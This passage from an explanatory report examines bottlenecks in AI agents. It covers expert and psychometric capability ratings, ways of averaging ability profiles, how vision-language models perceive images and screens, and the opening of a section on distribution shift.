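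The experts rated the best AI of any kind they could find on each scale, so the ratings don't describe any single system, and the five abilities at level 2 shouldn't be treated as the bottlenecks of 2024. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, the 3 for creativity was based on the game-playing program AlphaZero, and the 2 for problem solving was based on old-fashioned symbolic programs, while language models were only at level 1 for problem solving. An agent built on a language model therefore had a different profile from the published one.

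The levels are also hard to compare across scales, because some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. Hallucination, in which a model states false information as fact, ends at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but the ability to evaluate one's own knowledge critically appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The narrow range of ratings is also partly a result of the design, since the lower levels describe what AI had already achieved and the upper levels describe what remained.

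The OECD already knew that such ratings were difficult. Its *AI and the Future of Skills* project ran two pilots in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, in which 12 computer scientists rated AI on 13 tasks, such as giving a manicure, from exams that certify workers. *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* reports that in the first pilot, one expert's average confidence that AI could do the tasks was 30% and another's was 73%. In the second, the experts rated AI on each capability that a task required, and complained that the categories were unclear and the rating scale ambiguous. The five-level descriptions are a considerable improvement, but they still leave a lot to judgement.

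The published ratings are now two years old. They take account of a preview of OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, but not of later reasoning models, which the OECD left to the next edition. The OECD planned an update for early 2026, but its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* page listed no revised ratings in June 2026, and in July the OECD still described the indicators as a beta version. The indicators are now more useful for their descriptions of what AI would have to do next than for showing what current systems can do.

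### A psychometric definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) relies on tests instead of expert ratings. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as an educated adult's, and adapts the tests psychologists use on people to measure how close a system is to that standard.

The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has shaped nearly all major clinical intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test usually do well on others, but less predictably on vocabulary tests, the analysis will tend to identify memory as a separate factor. More than a century of such studies produced a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad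 abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow abilities such as mentally rotating a shape at the bottom.

Hendrycks and colleagues use ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares their list with an earlier version of the theory and finds that it leaves out six physical or sensory domains. Hendrycks and colleagues omitted touch and motor skills deliberately, to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

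| Domain (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (%) | 27 | 57 |

Language comprehension looks strongest here, as GPT-5 got full marks for reading. The domain closest to generalisation is on-the-spot reasoning, which means solving problems that habits and learned procedures can't solve alone. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for it, but got only half marks for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) and none for adaptation, which requires working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback of "right" or "wrong".

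GPT-5's score of 4 for visual processing overstates how well it could see. Half of that score came from generating images and videos, which the Lisbon agent never has to do. GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points for perceiving images and none of the 2 for visual reasoning, such as working out which flat pattern folds into a cube. It also got nothing for visually searching a complex scene, such as a maze. If generation were excluded, its score would be 2 out of 7, or 29%.

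Long-term memory storage is the ability to learn new information and retain it. The tests include recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day, summarising yesterday's draft of a novel, and applying a user's preferences over time without a reminder. GPT-5 scored zero on every part, the lowest score in its profile, which makes this ability the obvious candidate for a bottleneck.

### Averaging an uneven profile

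GPT-5's total of 57% is an arithmetic mean, so its full marks in mathematics make up for its zero in memory storage. Other ways of combining the same scores can give very different results.

Suppose agent A scores 90 for language comprehension, 80 for generalisation and 30 for perception, while agent B scores 60 for all three.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (90 + 80 + 30)/3 = 66.7 | 60 | A |
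| Geometric mean | ∛(90 × 80 × 30) = 60 | 60 | Neither |
| Minimum | 30 | 60 | B |

Abilities can fully substitute for one another under the arithmetic mean, and not at all under the minimum, which is the rule for a strict bottleneck. Under the geometric mean, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, but each extra point of strength makes up for less. Raising A's perception by ten points, from 30 to 40, lifts its geometric mean to 66. Raising both of its other abilities to 100, which takes 30 points in total, lifts it only to 67.

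The geometric mean suits tasks made of separate steps that must all succeed. If the scores were the percentage chances of passing three independent steps, A and B would be equally likely to complete the task, since 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.6³ = 0.216. But these scores are rarely probabilities, and the steps are often not independent, because errors in perception cause errors elsewhere.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts all of these measures into one family. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

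Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, the stricter harmonic mean when p is −1, and the minimum as p approaches minus infinity. Fourati objects that the arithmetic mean lets a system look general while it fails completely at something essential. Fourati proposes averaging Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1, so that a system needs a fairly even profile to score well.

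GPT-5 falls to 24% on that measure and GPT-4 to 7%. GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 58% in Fourati's version, one percentage point above the figure from Hendrycks and colleagues. Its geometric mean is 16% and its harmonic mean is 0%.

GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% doesn't mean much. Any zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. Replacing them with 1% instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 39%. Fourati also imagines a successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30 for memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be three points higher, but its geometric mean would be about 55%. A measure this sensitive to the difference between zero and almost zero isn't a good guide to how far a system has come. Fourati adds that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%, but there is no particular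 reason to expect percentages from unrelated tests to agree.

Still, the objection to the arithmetic mean is sound. People with severe amnesia are a partial parallel. Some of them reason and converse normally but can't live without help, and an average across their abilities would hide the memory deficit that makes them dependent. A profile of separate scores is therefore more useful than a total for finding bottlenecks.

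The weights matter as much as the formula, and the underlying theory of human abilities doesn't determine which weights are right. Hendrycks and colleagues give adaptation 1% of the total, the same as keeping a musical beat, although an agent on an unfamiliar website needs adaptation far more. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives sensory and motor ability half of the total, so a model with no marks in that category could score at most 50%.

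### Matching abilities to the demands of a task

Weights are easier to choose for a particular task than for intelligence in general. In May 2026 the OECD published an AI Exposure Measure, which compares AI's levels on the nine scales with the levels each occupation requires and combines the shortfalls into a gap index. The gaps were smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for jobs that depend on contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding and responsibility.

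*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) applies the same idea to individual test questions. According to *Scales++* (2025), which uses this method to select smaller sets of test questions, its 18 rubrics cover abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and spatial reasoning, as well as several kinds of knowledge. The language model GPT-4o rates how much each question demands of each ability or kind of knowledge, from 0 to 5. Researchers can compare these ratings with the questions an AI system gets right to build a profile of its abilities and predict how it will do on new questions.

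An invented example shows how this differs from looking for the lowest score. Suppose the Lisbon agent has an ability of 4 for verbal comprehension and 2 for spatial reasoning, and that each job places significant demands on only one of the two. The Rasch model, a standard formula from test theory, gives the chance of success as 1/(1 + e^(d − a)), where a is the agent's ability and d is the task's demand. The chance is 50% when ability equals demand.

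| Job | Main demand | Agent's ability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a hotel's email about arrival times | Verbal comprehension, 3 | 4 | 73% |
| Find two adjacent seats on a seat map | Spatial reasoning, 3 | 2 | 27% |
| Interpret a badly drafted refund clause | Verbal comprehension, 5 | 4 | 27% |

Spatial reasoning is the agent's weaker ability, but it is the bottleneck only for the seat map. For the refund clause, the bottleneck is the agent's stronger ability, because the task demands more of it than the agent has. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* goes beyond this formula by training prediction models, which it calls assessors, on the demand ratings.

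Predictions are useful because they can be tested against new results. If giving an assessor the spatial reasoning demands of each question doesn't improve its predictions, there is little reason to think that spatial reasoning limits the system on those questions. An improvement is weaker evidence that it does, since difficult questions often demand several things at once. If nearly every question with high spatial demands also has high logical demands, the data can't show which one caused the failures.

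The predictions also depend on the quality of the ratings. GPT-4o may misjudge how hard a task is for a newer model that works differently. *Scales++* includes a dimension for spatial reasoning but none for reading images, so a profile built on its dimensions would miss an agent's trouble with screenshots. Adding a scale for vision would fix this.

### Whether human categories suit machines

The ten domains come from factor analysis comparing people with one another, and the same tests may not measure the same things in machines. One working-memory task in *A Definition of AGI* is to put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order. A person who has heard the list must hold it in mind, but a language model can refer back to the words in its input at every step, so its success may reveal little about how it would keep track of a changing situation. If abilities depend on one another differently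 in machines, the human hierarchy can't show which weakness will cause others.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a definition has to start from them. If the question is whether AI can do what an educated adult can do, human abilities are the right checklist even if machines achieve them in other ways. The OECD adds the practical argument that human abilities stay fairly constant while AI benchmarks soon become too easy. A fixed list also makes it harder to change the standard later because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, nobody can drop an inconvenient domain after seeing the results without openly revising the definition. It also notes that covering ten domains is different from coping with new conditions, and that the people who apply the theory to AI still choose the tests and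 weights.

These replies successfully defend the checklist, but they don't show that human factors explain why machines fail. Someone looking for a bottleneck needs to know whether they do.

Training data can also distort scores. Psychologists have described many of these tests in print for decades, so a model may have seen the questions or close variants of them. Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, so testers can write new ones. This helps only if they do, and testers who write different questions may get different scores. Leaked answers raise scores, so they cast more doubt on claims that AI has reached human level than on claims that it has a weakness, because a model that fails a test it may have practised on probably does have the weakness.

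It is harder to show that a low score limits the system in practice. GPT-5's zero for memory storage suggests that it couldn't keep a user's preferences from one week to the next, but notes stored by the harness can partly make up for that. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) finds that such methods substantially improve what systems retain over long interactions, but still counts memory as a gap because most of it remains outside the model. For the Lisbon agent, a file containing "no overnight flights" may be enough. Notes would help much less with a skill that the agent has to build up over hundreds of bookings and that nobody can easily write down.

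Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. Developers can test a suspected bottleneck more directly by removing it and measuring the change. For example, a developer could give the Lisbon agent an accurate text description of every page instead of a screenshot, keep everything else the same, and repeat the same hundred bookings. If successes rose from 40 to 75, perception was holding the agent back on those sites. If they rose only to 42, something else was holding it back, even if the agent did badly on vision tests.

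## Perception: turning images and sensor data into something to act on

Replacing an agent's screenshot with an accurate description can show that perception limits it on a particular task. To find out why, researchers need to know where information gets lost between the image and the agent's action. They also need to distinguish errors in reading the image from errors in reasoning about it, because both can lead to the same wrong answer.

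### From pixels to a click

Suppose the Lisbon agent takes a screenshot of a flight calendar. The harness may shrink the image before the agent reads it, to save computing time. Halving its width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels. A digit that was eight pixels wide is now four, and at that size a 6 looks much like an 8. To tell them apart, the agent has to crop the original screenshot and look again.

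If the encoder divides the full-size screenshot into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, there are 100 × 60 = 6,000 patches. Each contains 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, since every pixel has a value for red, green and blue. The encoder converts each patch into a new list of numbers, or vector, and adds information about the patch's position. Successive layers of the network combine information from different patches, so the vector for the left half of a digit comes to reflect the right half too.

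How much of the picture the encoder preserves depends on how it was trained. Developers often train it to match pictures with their captions. Matching a picture to the caption "a calendar for June" teaches the encoder to recognise calendars and months. But captions rarely include details such as the selected date being third from the left in the second row, or eleven days being greyed out, so the encoder can lose information about position and count even when the image is sharp.

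Encoders are also small compared with the language models they are attached to. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists an encoder of 401 million parameters (adjustable weights) for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 2.8 trillion parameters in total, or about one parameter in 7,000. This ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because Kimi K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, but very little of the system is specialised for processing images.

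Many models then merge neighbouring patches. Merging them in groups of four reduces the 6,000 vectors to 1,500 image tokens, each summarising an area of 28 by 28 pixels. On a crowded page, that area could contain a checkbox, its tick and part of the label. A small connecting network converts the image tokens into the form the language model uses for words.

The language model processes the image tokens together with the user's request and outputs either an answer or the coordinates of a click. It may fail to use a detail that the encoder preserved, especially if its training data makes another reading more likely. For example, a model trained on thousands of calendars open on the current month may report the current month even when the image shows a different one.

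A single screenshot does not show what has changed. Systems that process video usually sample frames, perhaps one a second, so they miss an error message that appears and disappears between two frames.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed on puzzles drawn from materials for young children: it lost the fine detail of shapes, lost track of a line where it crossed others, failed to imagine a solid object from a flat picture, and missed the rule behind a visual pattern. In one puzzle, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three bins. The model described each route in words, jumped to the wrong line at a crossing and swapped two of the bins.

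Chen and colleagues think the underlying problem is that models turn shapes into something like a verbal description, and language describes exact contours poorly. They inferred this from the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what happened inside the network. Their test of image generators, which answer by drawing on the picture, counts against this explanation. On 280 puzzles adapted for the generators, the best of the three solved 18.3%, and none solved a single maze. If words were the main obstacle, drawing should have helped most with mazes, though the comparison is rough because the systems and scoring differ.

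### Separating seeing from reasoning

To separate the two kinds of error, researchers can give a model the same problems once as images and once as text. Take some invented scores. A model solves 90 of 100 puzzles from text and 60 from images. Let p be the share of images that it reads correctly. If it solves 90% of the puzzles it reads correctly and none of those it misreads, then

0.60 = 0.90 × p, so p = 0.60/0.90 ≈ 0.67

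The model misreads about a third of the images, and its reasoning fails on a tenth of the puzzles it reads correctly. Perception is the larger problem, but the exact figure depends on assumptions that often don't hold.

| Assumption | Implied share of images read correctly |
|---|---|
| As above | 67% |
| The model guesses right on a quarter of the puzzles it misreads | (0.60 − 0.25)/(0.90 − 0.25) = 54% |
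| The ten puzzles it can't solve from text are all among those it misreads | 60% |
| It reads all ten of those puzzles correctly | 70% |
| The text version is itself hard to read, and with perfect sight the model would solve 95% | 0.60/0.95 = 63% |

The text can also make a puzzle easier. If it lists "a red square inside a blue ring", somebody has already picked out the objects and decided that their colours and positions matter.

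*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison on 480 simple puzzles from the ConceptARC collection. The solver gets a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The text version shows each grid as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

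| Solver | From text | From images | From images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

Dividing o3's image score by its text score gives an implied perception rate of 7%. With access to Python, the model could run image-analysis software on the picture. Dividing its image score with Python by its text score with Python, which was 75.6%, gives an implied rate of 39%. The network was the same in both conditions, so it is hard to treat either figure as a measure of how well o3 perceives images. The models often got even the size of the grid wrong, and software can partly correct that error.

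Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state each puzzle's rule in words. With the puzzles given as images and Python available, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the intended rule for 23.5% of them but produced the right grid for only 5.8%. For o3 the figures were 40.0% and 29.2%. In many cases, then, a model could work out the rule from the images but couldn't produce the grid cell by cell. An agent that has to recognise a sold-out flight needs the first ability much more than the second.

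The scores from text, by contrast, can overstate how well a model understood the puzzles. When o3 could use Python, about 27% of its correct answers from text came with a rule that was wrong or that the puzzle's designers had not intended. The figure for people was about 7%, although many of their rules were missing or unclear. In one puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted shapes partly by the digits that stood for their colours. Those digits don't exist in the picture, so the text version provided a shortcut as well as making the puzzle easier to read. Developers have since replaced all three models, and the gap between text and images may be much smaller in their successors.

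Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, kept the puzzle images and added descriptions of them. A model first described each image without seeing the others, so that no description could reveal the pattern connecting them. A model then tried to solve the puzzle using both the images and the descriptions. When the same model did both stages, the success rate rose by 11 to 12.5 percentage points on each of three puzzle sets. The models were GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5, both from before 2025, so the scores are outdated, but the design is still useful.

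The most informative result came from giving one model another model's descriptions of the puzzles. In one set, called ACRE, the model must work out which combinations of objects make a board light up. LLaVA-1.5, the weaker model, solved 22% of these puzzles alone, 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o alone solved 93%. GPT-4o's descriptions therefore closed 60.5 points of the 71-point gap between the two models, although LLaVA-1.5 was still doing the reasoning.

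Wang and colleagues then sorted failures by hand. In the ordinary one-stage runs they examined, 103 of 120 failures began with a misread image. This count is biased towards perception errors because they assigned each failure to its earliest mistake, and when a model misreads a puzzle, the run doesn't show whether it would have reasoned well from a correct reading. On 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, adding descriptions cut perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, presumably because misreading had hidden some weak reasoning.

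Their claim that any gain from the descriptions must come from better perception seems too strong. The instructions told the model to look for the kinds of features people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes, which hints at what matters. Writing a description also gives the model more steps in which to work on the problem. A fairer control would have the model write equally long notes about something irrelevant, such as the style of the picture.

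Picking out objects can still be difficult when the input is text. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new ConceptARC-style puzzles and gave them to openly available models as rows of digits. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% overall and 83% of the puzzles about the centre of something, but only 40% of those about order, 36% of those about sameness and difference, and 33% of those about counting. In this format, a vertical line is the same digit at the same place in several rows, and nothing marks it as a single object. The model has to identify the object before it can count or compare it. It can also find every object and still miscount, so these low scores probably combine both kinds of error.

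Images and text have complementary strengths. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports that models shown a 20 by 20 grid as a picture often confused the value at one position with its neighbours. Text makes this mistake less likely, while a picture makes the overall arrangement easier to grasp, and the paper found that using both worked better than either alone. The type of network also matters. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) treated the related ARC-1 puzzles as pictures to transform into other pictures, and reached 60.4% with a vision network that had not been trained on language.

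### Tests of basic vision

In 2024 the paper *Vision language models are blind* reported that models that could discuss complicated photographs often couldn't tell whether two circles overlapped or count how often two lines crossed. BabyVision is a broader test of the same kind, with 388 questions that cover 22 types of task and use as little language and outside knowledge as possible. Sixteen adults with university degrees answered 94.1% correctly. In the January 2026 results, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%.

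| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic patterns | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Following a metro map | 91.7% | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| Folding paper in the mind | 95.8% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| Solving a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Counting stacked blocks, some hidden | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Finding the identical picture | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. All the children came from one school and the test was short, so the exact ages mean little, but the models of January 2026 clearly did much worse than children on many of these tasks.

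Six months later the scores were much higher. In July 2026 Moonshot published a table, reproduced by the news site ProPakistani, that gave 90.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for Moonshot's own Kimi K3. If those figures are right, the best model was less than four points behind the adults. Citing BabyVision as evidence that AI sees worse than a small child now means relying on results from models that developers have replaced.

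However, the models in Moonshot's table had Python, which they can use to enlarge part of a picture, measure distances or count regions of one colour. In the same table, Python added between 4.5 and 9.4 points to five models' scores on questions about charts in scientific papers. It multiplied o3's score on ConceptARC by five. Python could therefore have contributed a little or a lot to the BabyVision results. BabyVision's questions have also been public since January, and a developer could train on similar ones. For practical purposes, help from Python is legitimate because a harness can also provide it when a model is used for real work, although using it takes time.

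A high score on one visual test also doesn't guarantee a good one elsewhere. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3*, Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools, gives Kimi K3 an average of 56.0% on five other vision tasks, ranking it 53rd of 73 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 76.8%. Specialised charts are still difficult even for newer models. On a test in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* that uses charts such as the survival curves in medical studies, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 71% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%. Surge AI designed the test to cover perception, knowledge of the field and reasoning together. It could give the models the numbers behind each chart and ask the same questions to find out which of these causes the errors.

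### Reading and using a screen

A harness can give an agent structured text instead of a screenshot. This text often comes from the accessibility tree, which browsers build for software that reads pages aloud to blind users. The tree lists the controls on a page with their names and states, such as "button, Search flights, enabled", so the agent doesn't have to decipher small digits or guess what an icon means.

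The list has gaps too. It omits seat maps and other content that exists only as an image, and it may lack names for buttons that developers left unlabelled. It may also include a button without indicating that a cookie notice is covering it, which is obvious from the screenshot. A long page can produce thousands of entries, most of them irrelevant. Giving the agent both the list and the screenshot covers many of these gaps, but the agent then has to match each entry to the right place in the screenshot.

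The first version of OSWorld, a 2024 test in which agents carry out tasks on a real desktop, compared agents given structured text with agents given only screenshots. The best agent using structured text completed about 12% of tasks, compared with about 5% from screenshots alone and 72% for people. The agents used models of the GPT-4 generation. The difference suggests that reading the screen was a serious obstacle, but it was far from the only one, since even the agents with structured text failed most tasks.

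Locating a control takes more precision than recognising it. Suppose a checkbox is 20 pixels square on the full-size screen, the harness has halved the screenshot's width and height, and the model misjudges the checkbox's centre by six pixels. When the harness converts the coordinates back to the full-size screen, the error doubles to 12 pixels, and the click lands two pixels outside the box. With a full-size screenshot, a click six pixels off centre would have landed inside it. A harness can avoid the problem by numbering the controls and letting the model choose a number, provided the harness has found all the controls.

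Noticing change is even harder. The Lisbon agent needs July, but the calendar shows June, so it clicks "next month". The page takes a second to respond, but the harness takes its next screenshot after half a second, when the calendar still shows June. The agent reads the screenshot correctly but treats it as current, so it concludes that the click failed and clicks again. Both clicks register, the calendar moves to August, and the agent may go on to pick a date in the wrong month.

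Waiting until the page stops changing works on simple sites, but not on pages with advertisements that never stop moving. It is more reliable for the agent to state in advance what the click should do and then check for that result. If July hasn't appeared, the agent waits and looks again before repeating the click. Every click then requires at least one extra look.

On OSWorld 2.0, the June 2026 version of the benchmark, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced "a new frontier on computer and browser use" and reported that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. That score includes credit for parts of unfinished tasks, so comparing it with the earlier 20.6% doesn't show that performance more than tripled in three months.

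Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks with ten steps each. One gets seven steps right in every task but finishes none, while the other finishes seven tasks and gets nowhere with the other three. Both score 70% under partial scoring, but full completion is the more relevant measure for a user who wants a whole holiday booked. Since a finished task earns full credit, a partial score of 72.6% means that the agent finished at most 72.6% of the tasks, and possibly far fewer. GPT-6 Astra may well be much better than the agents tested in June, but we would need its rate of full completion to know by how much.

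### Cars, robots and things out of sight

Driverless cars have some advantages over screen agents. Many combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, so they don't have to infer depth from a flat picture. They can also compare their surroundings with a detailed map. But they have to react within fractions of a second while the scene changes, and people and objects keep disappearing behind others.

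Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. Its records don't include the distance driven, so they can't give a crash rate on their own. A company may have more crashes simply because its cars drive more.

Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles the company's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would be expected to have. This is the company's own analysis, and it covers only places where Waymo chose to operate. The result also reflects the whole system, including maps, cautious driving and remote staff who can advise a car that is stuck. Still, it would be very hard to achieve if the cars regularly failed to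 see pedestrians. In these conditions, perception is good enough for safe driving most of the time, and the open problem is rare situations.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. According to the recall report that Cruise filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, for which its normal response was to pull out of traffic.

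The engineering firm Exponent, which reviewed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the woman's lower legs were in view of one of the car's cameras the whole time. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them as belonging to a person. A human driver who had just seen someone fall in front of the car would assume she was still there, even if she was out of sight. The sensors supplied some of the information needed, but the software failed to connect it with what had happened a moment earlier. Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay where it was after a crash of this kind. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

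Robots that handle objects also need some information that isn't visible. When a robot picks up a wine glass, its own hand hides the points of contact. A camera can't directly measure how heavy the glass is, how slippery it is or how hard the fingers are pressing. Many depth sensors also work poorly on glass, because much of their light passes through it. Force and touch sensors can supply the missing information, but a slip can be over in a fraction of a second, so the robot needs a fast control loop that doesn't wait for a large model to process an image.

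Data on touch are scarce too. The internet contains billions of pictures with captions but hardly any recordings of what it feels like to hold a glass. Developers have to collect such recordings with real robots, which is slow, or generate them in simulations, which don't reproduce contact and friction accurately. Perception could therefore stop limiting agents that work on screens years before it stops limiting robots.

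### More data or a model of the world

One view is that the remaining failures come from low resolution and too little suitable training data, and that ordinary progress will remove them. The other is that a system can't perceive a situation properly without an internal model of the world that tracks things the system can't currently see and predicts the effects of its actions.

Yuan and Chua (2026), in *Situation Perception*, argue for an internal model. They describe a loop, which in simplified form has three parts:

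- zₜ = S(mₜ, xₜ, gₜ). The system combines its memory m, its current observation x and its goal g into an estimate z of the situation.
- ẑₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ, do(a)). It predicts the situation that would follow if it took action a.
- δₜ = D(ẑₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁). After acting, it measures the difference between the predicted and the actual situation, and uses it to correct its memory and its predictions.

In the calendar example, z is "June is showing", and the prediction after the click is "July is showing". If the next screenshot shows June, the agent can infer that either the click failed or the picture is out of date, and that it should look again before clicking. The notation do(a), from the study of causation, means that the system itself performs the action. An agent may notice that fares tend to be higher after many searches, but it can't tell from this whether its own searches raise the fare or people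 search more in busy seasons.

*Situation Perception* is a position paper and reports no experiments. Yuan and Chua acknowledge that its equations don't require a particular design. A large vision-language model could in principle learn to do all of this internally. So the two sides could agree that perception needs some model of the world, but still disagree about whether one develops from more of the same training or only if developers train systems to predict the consequences of actions.

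BabyVision provides some evidence for each side. Kimi K3 scored 85.7% and is still a language model with a small image encoder, which suggests that getting most of the way didn't require a new kind of system. But size alone did not produce the improvement. In the January tests, Qwen3-VL models with 4, 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters scored 14.6%, 13.1%, 17.4% and 22.2%. Going from 8 to 235 billion parameters, about a 29-fold increase, added only nine points. If scaling is closing the gap, it's probably through better data, higher resolution and tool use.

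The pattern of failures in January doesn't settle the matter either. Counting partly hidden blocks was among the hardest tasks, as believers in internal models would predict. But the systems tested did equally badly at finding two identical pictures, which only requires comparing fine details in plain view. And because each BabyVision question uses one still picture, even a perfect score couldn't show that a system tracks things over time.

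Better tests would have different expected results under the two views. Yuan and Chua propose testing whether systems remember hidden objects, predict the effects of actions and recover from errors. Researchers could run these tests while holding picture quality constant.

| Test | Expected if detail is the problem | Expected if an internal model is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the relevant part of the picture and repeat the question | Most errors disappear | Errors remain wherever the answer depends on something hidden |
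| Show a large, clear object, then hide it for 1, 5 or 20 seconds | The system still knows where it is | The system loses it once it is out of sight |
| Before each click, ask the agent what the next screen will show | Clearer screenshots improve the predictions | Predictions about unfamiliar pages stay poor however clear the screenshots are |
| Secretly make one click fail | The agent misses small differences and notices large ones | The agent carries on even when the difference is obvious |

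A system could also pass these tests because it had practised them, so the objects and pages would have to differ from those in its training data. If practice with one set of hidden objects led to success with very different ones, that would support the view that data is enough, whereas a need for separate practice with every new kind of object would support the view that something is missing.

Yuan and Chua's simplest example is the question of where an apple will go when someone lets go of it. Any chatbot will answer in writing that the apple falls, so the written question is no use as a test by itself. Written questions are good controls for visual tests, however, just as text versions are for puzzles. Researchers could describe a ball rolling behind a box and someone carrying the box away with the ball inside, ask where the ball is, and then repeat the question with a video of the scene.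 A system that fails both versions can't reason about hidden objects. One that passes only the text version can reason about them but doesn't apply that reasoning to what it sees, and the next step would be to repeat the video at a higher resolution and frame rate.

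## Generalisation: coping with situations not seen in training

An agent that reads every screen correctly can still fail because a situation is unlike anything it met in training. Developers can't test for this just by collecting more of the data they already have. Researchers have therefore built puzzles and games meant to be new to every system, and in 2026 the scores on the best-known of them rose from almost zero to full marks. The significance of that rise depends largely on how one defines "new".

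### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

Let f be a system that receives an input x, for which the right response is y. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each answer, for instance 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. If the training cases come from a distribution P, the system's expected error on that distribution is

err_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)]

This is the average loss over random cases from P. If the cases in use come from a different distribution Q, the user cares about err_Q(f) instead. Distribution shift is the difference between P and Q.

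Developers usually set aside part of their data, train the system on the rest, and then measure its average loss on the held-out part. The held-out cases also come from P, so as their number grows, the average approaches err_P(f), which may be far from err_Q(f). Here are some invented figures for the Lisbon agent.

| Kind of booking site | Agent's error | Share of training and test data | Share in use |
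|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calendar | 2% | 90% | 40% |
| Unusual calendar | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Booking by chat only | 70% | 0% | 20% |
| Expected error | | 5.8% | 30.8% |

With 2,500 held-out bookings, the developer would know the 5.8% to within about one percentage point but have no warning of the 30.8%. If the developer learned how common unusual calendars are in use, they could reweight the first two rows, but that could not reveal the 70% because the test set contains no chat-only sites.

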